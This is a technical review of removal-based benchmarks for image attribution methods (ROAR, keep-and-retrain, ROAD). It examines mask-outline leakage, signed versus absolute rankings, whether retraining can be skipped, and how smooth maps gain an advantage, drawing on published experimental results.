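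Hooker and colleagues called keep-and-retrain "a poor discriminator between estimators". Cai and colleagues reply that the comparison made ROAR look more discriminating than it is, because it mixed signed methods with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose scores have no sign. The figures support them. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, ROAR separated the gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation by only about 4 to 5 percentage points at 90% removal. In the table above, the gap between the best and worst methods under keep-and-retrain is 4.6 points on MNIST, 11.3 on CIFAR-10 and 11.6 on STL-10, compared with 8.1, 10.1 and 5.2 under ROAR.

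Another argument for keep-and-retrain is that it ranks IG first on all three datasets, as theory predicts. But IG leads SmoothGrad by only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, less than the standard deviation of IG's runs. The argument is also partly circular, since evaluators run such tests to find out whether methods with good theoretical properties work in practice.

### Ranking by absolute value

Another remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a result in which accuracy is 6 points lower for IG than for random removal, but they probably got that result by training only the network's last layer. Their example photograph shows a kite. Of their datasets, only ImageNet has a kite class, and on ImageNet they trained only the last layer. The longer version of their paper reports accuracies of 6.9% for IG and 13.0% for random removal in the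 ImageNet experiment. They publish no table for the absolute-value ranking with full retraining.

The squared single maps of Hooker and colleagues come close to that missing test, because squaring ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. With full retraining, these maps did slightly better than random removal, which supports the Sign issue as an explanation for why signed maps did worse than random.

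The remedy also failed in one of Cai and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-10, with 90% removed and only the last layer trained, accuracy was 19.1% for random removal and 19.7% to 20.3% for the three methods ranked by absolute value.

### Fine-tuning only the classification head

Retraining for every method and removal share takes a lot of computation, so Cai and colleagues also fine-tune the original network on a subset of the damaged images. The fastest version, KAFT-C, keeps the highest-ranked pixels and changes only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training epochs, it is 100 times as fast as full retraining. Freezing the other layers also keeps the tested network closer to the one the attribution explains.

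However, the frozen layers are still not adapted to damaged images. On CIFAR-10 with a random 90% of pixels removed, full retraining reached 63.3% accuracy and head-only fine-tuning reached 19.1%. Both networks saw equally damaged images, so the 44-point gap comes from the frozen layers and the shorter training, not from missing information. KAFT-C therefore brings back much of the problem that retraining was meant to solve.

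Cai and colleagues score a method by the area between two accuracy curves, one measured with the highest-ranked pixels kept and the other with the pixels that have the largest absolute scores removed. On CIFAR-10, IG scored 20.0, SmoothGrad 5.2 and the gradient −1.4. On ImageNet, IG scored 21.5 with a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with Swin-T, a vision transformer. Averaging IG over noisy paths raised the scores to about 30 for both networks. So the test does not automatically favour IG, even though it fills removed pixels with IG's own baseline.

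They suggest two causes for the failure on Swin-T. One is cancellation between features, and the other is that most of the path lies where the output is already saturated. The function $(x_1-x_2)^2$ shows how cancellation works. The straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ keeps both inputs equal, so both gradients are zero along the path and IG gives each input a score of 0. But setting either input to 0 on its own would change the output from 0 to 1. Noisy paths leave the straight line and can pick up such effects.

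*MambaLIFT* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for another type of vision network, uses a similar score without retraining. It ranks pixels by absolute attribution value and compares the areas under the MoRF and LeRF curves. It mainly fills removed pixels with the mean colour, and uses a blur as a check.

The IG-SG results of Rong and colleagues suggest that the leak raises the two curves for retrained networks by different amounts, so comparing the curves would not cancel it. At 50% removal, the visible mask left by the constant fill reduced the gap between LeRF and MoRF accuracy by more than half, from 13.8 points with the linear fill to 6.4.

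### Whether the Sign issue rules out a leak

The experiments of Cai and colleagues do not rule out a mask leak, because their constant fill leaves the outline visible and they did not train a network on masks alone in either version of their paper. Srinivas and Fleuret had already warned in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained model additional cues.

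A leak would also produce their main result. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with each method was similar whether the highest or the lowest tenth of pixels remained, and in both cases it was well above the accuracy with random masks. The Sign issue attributes this to strong evidence at both ends of the ranking. With a leak, the masks' outlines would reveal the class in both orders, while random masks would reveal nothing. On MNIST, IG came last under ROAR and first under keep-and-retrain, as IG-SG did in the experiments of Rong and colleagues.

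Informative mask outlines could also partly explain IG's first place under keep-and-retrain, where a leak raises a method's score. Freezing every layer except the head should make the outlines harder to learn, but the frozen features may still respond to shapes.

The results of Rong and colleagues suggest that both effects are real. Agreement between the orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 when the fill changed. The sign issue cannot explain this rise, because changing the fill leaves the masks and the surviving pixels unchanged. A leak should only raise accuracy, so it cannot explain the loss seen with GB-SG. With the linear fill, removing GB-SG's highest-ranked tenth of pixels lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 72.8%, and removing its lowest-ranked tenth lowered it to 72.9%. The lowest-ranked pixels therefore contained a lot of evidence, as one would expect if many of them had strongly negative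 scores. For IG-SG, removing the lowest-ranked tenth had a much smaller effect, leaving accuracy at 81.4%, compared with 69.7% after removing the highest-ranked tenth.

### An experiment to separate the two explanations

An evaluator could compute one set of signed masks and build three datasets from it, each with its own retrained network:

| Images | If outlines keep accuracy high | If negative pixels keep accuracy high |
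|---|---|---|
| ROAR images with a constant fill | High | High |
| Same masks and fill, with surviving values from a randomly chosen photograph | High | Near 10% |
| Same masks and surviving values, with a fill that hides the mask | Near random removal | Above random removal |

In the second dataset, the values in the surviving positions are unrelated to the label, so any accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing must come from the outline. In the third, the surviving values are intact and the outline is hard to see. Accuracy on the third dataset needs to be compared with accuracy after random removal with the same fill, because the fill itself affects accuracy.

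The share of pixels removed also affects how visible the mask is. At 90%, the linear fill would leave isolated sharp pixels in a blurred image, and their positions would reveal the mask. Removing 30% or 50% would hide the mask better. Repeating the experiment with absolute-value masks would then show how much accuracy falls when the strongly negative pixels are also removed. The second dataset would show whether the new outlines are more or less informative than the old ones.

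## Whether the retraining step can be skipped

Retraining tests need a new network for every attribution method and every share of pixels removed. Rong and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks for their Food-101 experiments alone. They concluded that once the fill hid the mask, testing with the original network would nearly always rank the methods in the same order as retraining. Their test, ROAD (remove and debias), uses the noisy linear fill and requires no retraining.

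### The ROAD procedure

1. Take a trained network and compute an attribution map for each test image.
2. Choose a share of pixels to remove. Mark the highest-ranked pixels under MoRF (most relevant first) or the lowest-ranked under LeRF (least relevant first).
3. Fill the marked pixels with noisy linear imputation.
4. Give the filled-in images to the original network and measure its accuracy.
5. Repeat with other shares. Rong and colleagues used seven, from 10% to 90%.

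For a network $f$ and $N$ test images with true labels $c_i$ and filled-in versions $x'_i$, the score at each share is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[f(x'_i)=c_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. As in the retraining tests, a good method has low accuracy under MoRF and high accuracy under LeRF.

The map explains the network's prediction, but the score uses the true label. The prediction and the label differ for the 15.5% of CIFAR-10 test images that the original network misclassified. Suppose the network labels a cat as a dog. A good map marks the pixels that favoured "dog", and filling them may change the prediction to "cat". This raises accuracy, which counts against the map under MoRF. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring only the images that the network originally classified correctly.

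### How much there is for retraining to correct

Hooker and colleagues retrained the model to rule out failures caused by unfamiliar images. Rong and colleagues argue that a natural-looking fill leaves little of this problem for retraining to correct. They write that a perfectly filled image would not be unusual at all.

Their accuracies for IG-SG (SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients) on CIFAR-10 allow a check. These are the retrained network's accuracy minus the original network's under MoRF, in percentage points:

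| Fill | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 30.9 | 53.6 | 60.3 | 62.2 | 54.3 |
| Noisy linear | 2.1 | 13.2 | 21.9 | 29.6 | 35.8 |
| GAIN | 0.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 33.9 |

With the linear fill, the original network is almost as accurate as the retrained one when a tenth of the pixels are removed. The difference grows with the share removed, and at 90% the original network classifies only 24.6% of the images correctly, compared with 60.4% for the retrained one. GAIN, the generative fill, produces the smallest difference at every share, as the argument predicts. Unfamiliar images may not explain the whole difference, because a retrained network can also learn to use outlines, or clues in the surviving pixels that the original network ignored.

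If the fill restored every pixel exactly, accuracy would stay at 84.5% for every attribution method, so the test could not be used to compare them.

Retraining can also lower accuracy. When GB-SG (SmoothGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation) selected the top tenth of pixels, accuracy on the linearly filled images was 74.6% for the original network and 72.8% for the retrained one. The retrained network had never seen an undamaged photograph, and it may also have learned to rely on outlines that predicted the class better in training than in testing. Song and colleagues warn that retraining may introduce its own distortions.

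### Agreement with debiased retraining and with ROAR

To find out whether retraining can be skipped, one should change only the network and keep the filled-in images the same. That means comparing ROAD with debiased retraining, which also uses the linear fill. A comparison between ROAD and ROAR changes the fill as well. Rong and colleagues report rank correlations over their eight attribution methods for both comparisons:

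| Tests compared | CIFAR-10, MoRF | CIFAR-10, LeRF | Food-101, MoRF | Food-101, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD and debiased retraining | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| ROAD and constant-fill retraining | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Debiased and constant-fill retraining | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Constant fill, with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| GAIN, with and without retraining | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

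Constant-fill retraining under MoRF is the original ROAR test. The paper's main results, 0.84 and 0.94, compare ROAD with debiased retraining and support the claim that retraining changes the ranking little when the fill is linear. But with a constant fill, skipping retraining produces a nearly unrelated ranking.

ROAD agrees less well with ROAR, at 0.66 and 0.61, and most of that disagreement seems to come from the fill. Debiased retraining, which differs from ROAR only in its fill, agrees with ROAR no better than ROAD does on CIFAR-10 and worse on Food-101. Under LeRF, all three tests largely agree, which fits the earlier finding that a constant fill distorts mainly the MoRF ranking.

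Similar accuracies with and without retraining do not guarantee similar rankings. On CIFAR-10, retraining changed the accuracy for IG-SG far less with GAIN than with the linear fill, yet the rankings with and without retraining agreed no better. If several methods have nearly equal accuracies, even a small change can reorder them.

Two tests with a correlation of 0.84 can also disagree about the best method. Suppose the best of eight methods in one test comes fourth in the other, and the next three each move up one place. The squared rank differences add up to $9+1+1+1=12$, and Spearman's coefficient is still $1-12/84\approx0.86$. This disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to separate good methods from bad ones than to someone who wants to identify the best one.

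### Whether disagreement with ROAR is a fault

On CIFAR-10, ROAR ranked IG-SG last among the four variants of Integrated Gradients. Under ROAD, Rong and colleagues list IG-SG among the best of the eight methods, together with plain Integrated Gradients and the squared and variance versions of Guided Backpropagation (GB-SQ and GB-Var). They also say that GB-Var does badly under both removal orders, presumably meaning GB-SG. With half the pixels removed, ROAD gave GB-SG 64.8% under MoRF and 59.7% under LeRF, compared with 45.6% and 81.0% for IG-SG.

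If IG-SG did badly in ROAR because its outlines revealed the class, ROAD has corrected an error. But IG-SG's images might be harder for the original network to classify for some reason unrelated to the importance of the removed pixels, in which case ROAD has introduced an error. ROAD's disagreement with ROAR doesn't show which explanation is right, since a test that ranked methods at random would disagree with ROAR too.

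The agreement with debiased retraining is better evidence, because a meaningless ranking would be unlikely to match it. It still doesn't prove that either ranking is right, because the two tests use the same masks, fill and damaged test images, and a bias in any of these could affect both.

### Similar rankings with different accuracies

With 30% of the pixels removed under MoRF, IG-SG scores 67.3% in debiased retraining and 54.1% in ROAD. Starting from 84.5%, that is a drop of 17 points in one test and 30 in the other. Comparing IG-SG with GB-SG shows how the order can survive such differences. The figures are accuracies under MoRF, in per cent:

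| Test | Method | 10% removed | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased retraining | IG-SG | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| Debiased retraining | GB-SG | 72.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 67.8 | 59.4 |
| ROAD | IG-SG | 67.7 | 54.1 | 45.6 | 36.9 | 24.6 |
| ROAD | GB-SG | 74.6 | 68.7 | 64.8 | 57.7 | 32.6 |

IG-SG ranks above GB-SG up to 70% removal, both with debiased retraining and with ROAD, which skips retraining. At 50%, IG-SG leads by 3 points with retraining and by 19 with ROAD. At 90%, GB-SG leads by one point with retraining, while IG-SG still leads by eight with ROAD.

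ROAD's wider gaps make its rankings easier to reproduce. Its accuracies for these two methods also vary less between runs, by about 0.1 points or less, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points for the retrained networks. But every ROAD run uses the same trained network, so the small variation mostly reflects the noise in the fill. It doesn't show how the ranking would change for a second network trained the same way.

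The size of a gap is hard to interpret. IG-SG's 19-point lead may mean that the original network depended heavily on the pixels IG-SG selected, or part of the lead may arise because filling those pixels made the images less like the network's training data. ROAD accuracies are therefore safer for ranking methods than for measuring how much evidence each one removed.

### What debiasing means without retraining

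ROAD trains no network that could learn to read the outlines, so its fill must be correcting something other than the leak.

The accuracies support the same conclusion. When IG-SG removed 30% of the pixels under MoRF, replacing the constant colour with the linear fill lowered the retrained network's accuracy from 75.6% to 67.3% but raised the original network's accuracy from 22.0% to 54.1%. A leak through the outline of the removed pixels makes accuracy too high, whereas the original network's accuracy with a constant fill was, if anything, too low.

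Two explanations remain for the improvement. The linear fill makes the images more like those the network was trained on. It may also weaken the network's reaction to the shapes of the removed areas. The experiments of Rong and colleagues do not separate these effects. The control with masks from images of another class could help separate them too. If outlines influence the original network, its wrong predictions should more often be the class that the mask came from.

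The information-theoretic analysis also applies less directly to ROAD, because it concerns what an ideal classifier could achieve. For any particular network $f$,

$$\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } x'\;\le\;\text{best accuracy on } x'$$

Retraining tries to close the gap between the two sides by adapting the network to the new images, whereas ROAD skips this step and leaves the gap in place. The original network classified 22.0% of the constant-fill images correctly, but a retrained network reached 75.6%, so the images contained enough information for at least that accuracy. A low ROAD accuracy therefore shows that the original network failed on the filled-in images, which may still contain the evidence. The case for ROAD depends on the measured agreement between rankings, which the formal analysis does not guarantee.

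### Which network the score describes

ROAD tests the network that the attribution map explains, whereas ROAR tests a retrained replacement. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call this use of a replacement the major limitation of retraining tests, including their own. Such tests rely on the replacement learning the same features as the original. Shah et al. cite evidence that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features, but it is hard to check on ordinary photographs whether the two networks do.

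A test without retraining can distinguish one network's explanations from another's. In Jain and colleagues' LIME test, explanations for a ResNet-50 did no better than random ones when the removed patches were filled in. They also ran the test on a small vision transformer, which received no tokens for the removed patches. They used four sets of explanations: the transformer's own, those of an identical transformer trained from a different random start, those of a ResNet-50, and random ones. Removing patches according to the transformer's own explanations changed its predictions most, followed by those of the second transformer. Using the ResNet-50's explanations or the random ones changed few predictions.

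So testing the original network without retraining has an advantage only if its response to the distortion from masking does not hide the effect of the removed information.

Shah and colleagues also describe data on which a retraining test cannot distinguish correct attribution maps from incorrect ones. Every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so all the features are equally informative. Suppose the features are the pixels of an image that is either all bright or all dark, and the original network uses only the centre pixel. A correct map ranks that pixel first, but a retrained network can classify the image from any remaining pixel, so it reaches 100% accuracy whatever the ranking.

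Testing the original network with a mid-grey fill would expose the difference, because accuracy would fall to chance once the centre pixel was grey. ROAD would miss it, because the neighbouring pixels are as bright or as dark as the centre pixel was, so the linear fill would restore nearly the same value and accuracy would stay at 100%. In real photographs, a network that relies on one of several similar neighbouring pixels would pose a milder form of the same problem.

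### Tests in which skipping retraining went wrong

The evidence against skipping retraining includes an appendix by Shah and colleagues. Their measure, DiffROAR, keeps either the top or the bottom $k$ per cent of an image's values and compares the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with top }k\text{ kept}-\text{accuracy with bottom }k\text{ kept}$$

A positive score means the higher-ranked values are more useful for classification. Shah and colleagues ranked values by gradient size and compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to cause misclassification.

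With retraining, ordinary ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet when they kept less than about 40% of the values. Adversarially trained ResNets scored above zero. The results for multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutional filters, depended more on the data. Ordinary perceptrons scored above zero on SVHN (house numbers) but no better than a random ranking on Fashion MNIST (clothing pictures).

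Without retraining, the ResNets showed the same contrast between ordinary and adversarial training. The contrast disappeared for the perceptrons, and both kinds of training gave scores above zero. Shah and colleagues suspected that how unfamiliar the damaged images were depended on the architecture and dataset. They considered the scores especially unreliable when little of the image was left, and kept the retraining step.

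Gradients may explain some networks better than others, so variation between architectures is not by itself a sign of error, and the retrained scores varied too. The stronger reason to distrust the unretrained scores is that skipping retraining changed the conclusion about whether adversarial training matters for perceptrons.

However, Shah and colleagues set removed values to zero and treated each colour channel separately, so a pixel could lose its red value and keep its green and blue ones. This left coloured speckle as well as black pixels. Their result agrees with the correlations of 0.15 and 0.12 that Rong and colleagues found for constant fills under MoRF. Because they did not test ROAD, it does not show how the linear fill would have done.

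Shah and colleagues tried a second fill in the version with retraining, replacing the removed values on CIFAR-10 with random noise. The results did not change, and they argued that the choice of fill has no effect because every image gets the same treatment. But the position of the fill differs from image to image and can depend on the class. Noise is also easy to see next to natural pixels, so they compared one visible fill with another.

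Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tested explanations on the original network after setting the marked inputs to zero. Completely random explanations sometimes scored better than ones that matched the known answer. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, and this evidence too comes from a zero fill.

### Larger images and vision transformers

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between ROAD and debiased retraining on ImageNet or with a vision transformer. The correlations above come from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Food-101, both tested with the same eight gradient-based attribution methods.

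The nearest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, who trained new networks on ImageNet photographs with a random half of the patches missing. They then removed more and more patches from test images and counted how often the predictions changed. The new ResNet-50's predictions changed far less often than the original's. For a small vision transformer that received no tokens for missing patches, the new and original networks' predictions changed about equally often. They concluded that retraining is important for convolutional networks but unnecessary for transformers when the tokens for missing patches are dropped.

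That makes it plausible that ROAD would need retraining less on a transformer, but the experiment differs from ROAD. ROAD fills in pixels instead of dropping tokens, and it cannot drop a token when the mask removes only part of a patch. When a whole 16-by-16-pixel patch is missing, the linear fill replaces it with a blurred square, which the transformer still processes. Jain and colleagues also measured how often predictions changed, while ROAD's claim is about the ranking of attribution methods.

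### Running time

Rong and colleagues measured how long it took to evaluate Integrated Gradients on a single graphics card:

| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| ROAR | 3,903 s |
| Debiased retraining | 4,686 s |
| Constant fill, original network | 18.0 s |
| ROAD | 33.3 s |

At the same rate, testing all eight methods would take over ten hours with debiased retraining and under five minutes with ROAD. The linear fill adds only 15 seconds without retraining, because ROAD fills only the test images.

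The paper gives ROAD's running time as both 0.7% and 0.9% of ROAR's. The 0.9% figure is right for ROAR with its constant fill ($33.3/3903\approx0.9\%$), while 0.7% matches debiased retraining ($33.3/4686\approx0.7\%$). ROAD is more than a hundred times as fast as either.

ROAD also needs attribution maps only for the test images, while a retraining test needs them for the training images too. On CIFAR-10, ROAD therefore needs 10,000 maps instead of 60,000. This saves the most time with slow attribution methods such as SmoothGrad.

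### ROAD in current use

Rong and colleagues published their code, and the Quantus library includes an official implementation. Researchers now often use ROAD to support new attribution methods, on networks and datasets where nobody has compared ROAD with retraining. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses ROAD with 5,000 images and a ViT-B/16, and describes it as reducing leakage from the mask's shape. *H-Sets* (2026) plots ROAD accuracy curves for ImageNet as the highest-ranked features are removed.

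Papers also use "ROAD score" for different measures. Rong and colleagues reported accuracy, whereas *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) reports the fall in the network's confidence, averaged over removal shares from 10% to 90%. If confidence in the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the prediction stays correct, so accuracy does not change. The two measures can therefore rank methods differently, and the published correlations with retraining apply only to accuracy.

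*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, from May 2026, may depart further. It reports ROAD results on ImageNet "using a fixed imputer" and describes the test as designed to mitigate leakage. Rong and colleagues use "fixed" to mean a constant colour. But the 2026 paper also mentions random seeds for the imputer's noise, and a constant colour has no noise, so there is some doubt about which fill it used.

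If the fill was constant, the test was an ordinary removal test on the original network. It still avoids the leak that retraining creates, because no network learns to predict the class from the masks. But the altered images are still unlike those the network was trained on, and the network may react to the outlines of the masks.

The paper's main score in this test is accuracy under LeRF minus accuracy under MoRF, and its new method has the highest score on all three networks tested. For a related measure, the paper argues that this kind of subtraction cancels the bias from modified images. The bias cancels only if it is equal under both orders. In the CIFAR-10 results for IG-SG at 30% removal, the original network's accuracy with a constant fill was 54 points below the retrained network's under MoRF but only 17 points below it under LeRF. The original network's accuracy differed between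 the orders by 42 points with the constant fill and 28 with the linear fill. ROAD's evidence of agreement with debiased retraining also doesn't apply to a constant-fill version, whose ranking on CIFAR-10 correlated with that of debiased retraining at only 0.38 under MoRF and 0.03 under LeRF.

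## How smooth masks still gain an advantage after debiasing

Even a fill that hides a mask's outline does not change whether the removed pixels are scattered across the image or grouped together. Song and colleagues argue that this difference biases removal tests in favour of smooth attribution maps. In their paper, first published in 2023 and revised in June 2026, they blur attribution maps without using the photographs or the network, and the blurred maps usually score better than the originals under both ROAR and ROAD.

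### Why blurring cannot add information about the model

Let $A$ be the original map, $\tilde A$ the blurred one, and $E$ the combination of network and attribution method behind them. For a given photograph $X$, the information that both maps together contain about $E$ splits in two ways:

$$I(E;A\mid X)+I(E;\tilde A\mid A,X)=I(E;\tilde A\mid X)+I(E;A\mid\tilde A,X)$$

Anyone who has the original map can compute the blurred one, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

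$$I(E;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(E;A\mid X)$$

The data processing inequality also applies to information about the model, so blurring an attribution map can't add any. But ROAR scores a map by the class information left in the filled-in image, and the inequality doesn't limit how blurring changes that.

Song and colleagues give a counterexample with two pixels. The label is the value of pixel 1, and the original map reveals which of the two pixels the network relies on. The processed map always marks pixel 1, so it reveals nothing about the network. If the pixels are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a retrained network can reach these accuracies once the test has removed the marked pixel:

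| Network relies on | Accuracy with the original map | Accuracy with the processed map |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pixel 2 | 100% | 50% |

The processed map has the lower average accuracy, 50% against 75%, and so gets the better ROAR score.

The example also works when the network relying on pixel 2 does better than guessing, and so is worth explaining. Suppose pixel 2 agrees with pixel 1 in 90% of images, so that this network is 90% accurate. Retraining without pixel 2 still gives 100% accuracy, while retraining without pixel 1 gives 90%. The faithful map scores worse because the network does not use the more informative pixel. Cai and colleagues make the general point that a trained model need not use every informative feature in its data.

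The inequality covers whole maps, whereas ROAR uses only the mask of the top-ranked pixels, which weakens the inequality as an argument against ROAR. It also doesn't support the conclusion, in an earlier version of the paper, that the filled-in image can never gain information about the model from such processing. Suppose the maps of two networks have the same single highest pixel, but one has a cluster of slightly lower scores on the left and the other has it on the right. Removing only the top pixel produces the same mask for both. After blurring, the clusters rank highest, and the mask shows which network it came from.

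A map with less information is not necessarily a worse explanation. The average of ten thermometer readings contains no more information about the temperature than the ten readings do, yet it is usually a better estimate than any single one. Blurring could improve a noisy map in the same way. In the 2026 version, Song and colleagues conclude more modestly, and correctly, that a better ROAR ranking is not by itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

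### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

Song and colleagues chose blurring because of a comparison between two random masks. They used CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. One mask removes single pixels at random, and the other removes one random rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks, in per cent:

| Pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
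|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

Masking a rectangle that covered a tenth of the image reduced accuracy more than masking scattered pixels that covered seven tenths of it. Neither mask depends on the photograph or the network, so neither outline contains information about the class. Unfamiliar images don't explain the difference either, because each network was trained on the same kind of masked images it was tested on.

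Song and colleagues attribute this advantage to the redundancy of photographs. Most pixels closely resemble their neighbours, so removing a single pixel takes away little information. But a rectangle can cover a bird's whole head, along with every pixel that might have helped to reconstruct it.

This may explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects, did so well in the experiments of Hooker and colleagues. With 90% of the pixels removed, VarGrad applied to Guided Backpropagation left 5.2% accuracy on the bird photographs of Birdsnap. Removing a random rectangle of the same size left 5.3% on CUB-200, though the near-match may be a coincidence because the datasets, fill colours and training differ. Still, Hooker and colleagues compared every method with removing randomly scattered pixels, which left 38.1% on Birdsnap. A method that removes solid areas could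 lower accuracy more than that control does without finding anything the network used.

### The blurring experiments

In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200, Song and colleagues filtered attribution maps before ranking the pixels. The max-pooling filter replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3-by-3 block. The Gaussian filter replaces each score with an average of nearby scores, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel.

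They applied both filters to maps from gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and others, mostly after squaring the scores. Squaring makes the ranking ignore signs, so the strongly negative pixels that Cai and colleagues worry about don't survive removal. The text names ten maps, including a random ranking and a Sobel edge filter, but the counts cover nine. With three datasets and removal shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, that makes 81 comparisons for each filter. The mean accuracy fell, which counts as a better score, in almost all of them:

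| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

If the filters made no difference, accuracy should fall in about half of the comparisons. The 81 comparisons are not independent, since they reuse the same datasets and closely related maps, but results this one-sided are hard to attribute to chance. The counts don't show the size of the effect, which varied with the dataset, the method and the share of pixels removed, and was largest on CUB-200.

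A single row of ten pixels shows what the filters do. Suppose the test removes the three pixels with the highest scores, and a plain average over three pixels stands in for the Gaussian filter:

| Map | Scores | Pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 5, 6, 7, 0 | 3, 8, 9 |
| Average of three | 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, 1.7, 3.7, 6, 4.3, 2.3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Highest of three | 0, 9, 9, 9, 0, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 2, 3, 4 |

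Both filters turn a scattered selection into a solid one, but in different places. Averaging favours the cluster on the right, while max-pooling builds a block around the lone peak on the left. If that peak is noise, max-pooling spreads it instead of suppressing it as averaging does. Yet max-pooling improved the scores almost as often as the Gaussian filter did, which suggests that removing noise from the maps is not the main reason for the gain.

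Grad-CAM was the exception, with inconclusive results on all three datasets. It computes its scores from a network's internal feature maps, which are much coarser than the photograph, and enlarges the result. Its maps are therefore already smooth, and a filter a few pixels wide barely changes them. The inconclusive results are expected if smoothness produces the gain.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had already noticed the effect in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. They ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 to test their own method, InputIBA, which produces finely detailed maps. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth mask, scored slightly better. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the gap closed. They concluded that all these methods identify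 important features, and did not treat the result as a problem with ROAR.

### Measuring smoothness

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a mask $M$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(M)=\sum_{i,j}|M_{i+1,j}-M_{i,j}|+|M_{i,j+1}-M_{i,j}|$$

Every term is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the pairs of neighbours in which the test removes one pixel and keeps the other, which is the length of the border between the removed and surviving areas. On a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, removing the left half gives a total variation of 32. Removing a random half of the pixels gives about 992, because about half of the 1,984 neighbouring pairs differ.

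Song and colleagues plotted ROAR accuracy against total variation for the unfiltered maps and fitted a straight line for each dataset and removal share. Accuracy was lower for smoother masks. The lines accounted for 83% to 96% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.96), so smoothness alone predicted most of the differences between attribution methods.

Each line is fitted to only about ten methods, so a few very smooth or very scattered maps can dominate the fit. Methods that find the right pixels might also produce smoother maps. The filtering experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because they change a map's smoothness while keeping the network and attribution method the same.

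### How this differs from a leak

Song and colleagues present their finding as separate from class information leakage. The two do have opposite effects on accuracy, since a leak through the mask's outline keeps it too high, while a solid hole lowers it by destroying more evidence.

| Cause | Effect on accuracy | Gains under MoRF | Gains under LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outline reveals the class | Higher | Methods with uninformative outlines | Methods with informative outlines |
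| The removed area is solid | Lower | Smooth maps | Scattered maps |

The last entry is an inference, since Song and colleagues removed only the highest-ranked pixels. Under LeRF (least relevant first), a smooth map also removes a solid area, which should lower accuracy unless the area is just background. If so, solid holes are another reason the two removal orders disagree, and hiding the outline would not remove this effect.

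Under ROAR, the outline of an object-shaped mask raises accuracy and its solid interior lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. A fill that hides the outline removes only the first error, which could make the advantage of smooth maps larger than before. The filters improved scores in two more of the 81 comparisons under ROAD than under ROAR, but that is too small a difference to support this.

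The linear fill may add to the advantage. It rebuilds pixels from their neighbours, so it would repair most of the damage from a scattered mask but little from a solid one. This too is an inference, because Song and colleagues did not measure how much evidence the fill restores.

Smoothing a given map usually improves its score, but the results of Rong and colleagues show that smoothness does not fully determine which of two methods ranks higher. With the linear fill and retraining on CIFAR-10, the squared and variance versions of Integrated Gradients ranked below the plain and SmoothGrad versions under MoRF (most relevant first). The squared and variance versions tend to remove whole objects, so they should have ranked first if solid holes decided the ranking. Under ROAD, however, the squared and variance versions of Guided Backpropagation were among the best methods.

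### Whether the ROAD runs involved retraining

ROAD, as Rong and colleagues define it, scores the original network rather than a retrained one. In their appendix, Song and colleagues describe training strategies for their ROAD experiments. They used the MMClassification software framework and followed its settings for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on CUB-200. These strategies may describe only how they trained the original networks, but they never state whether they trained one network per dataset or a new one for every set of masks.

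If the second experiment used newly trained networks, it tested debiased retraining, and its results apply to ROAD only indirectly. Rong and colleagues found that the two tests ranked methods similarly, but they used only unfiltered maps. Nobody has checked whether blurring the maps affects both tests in the same way.

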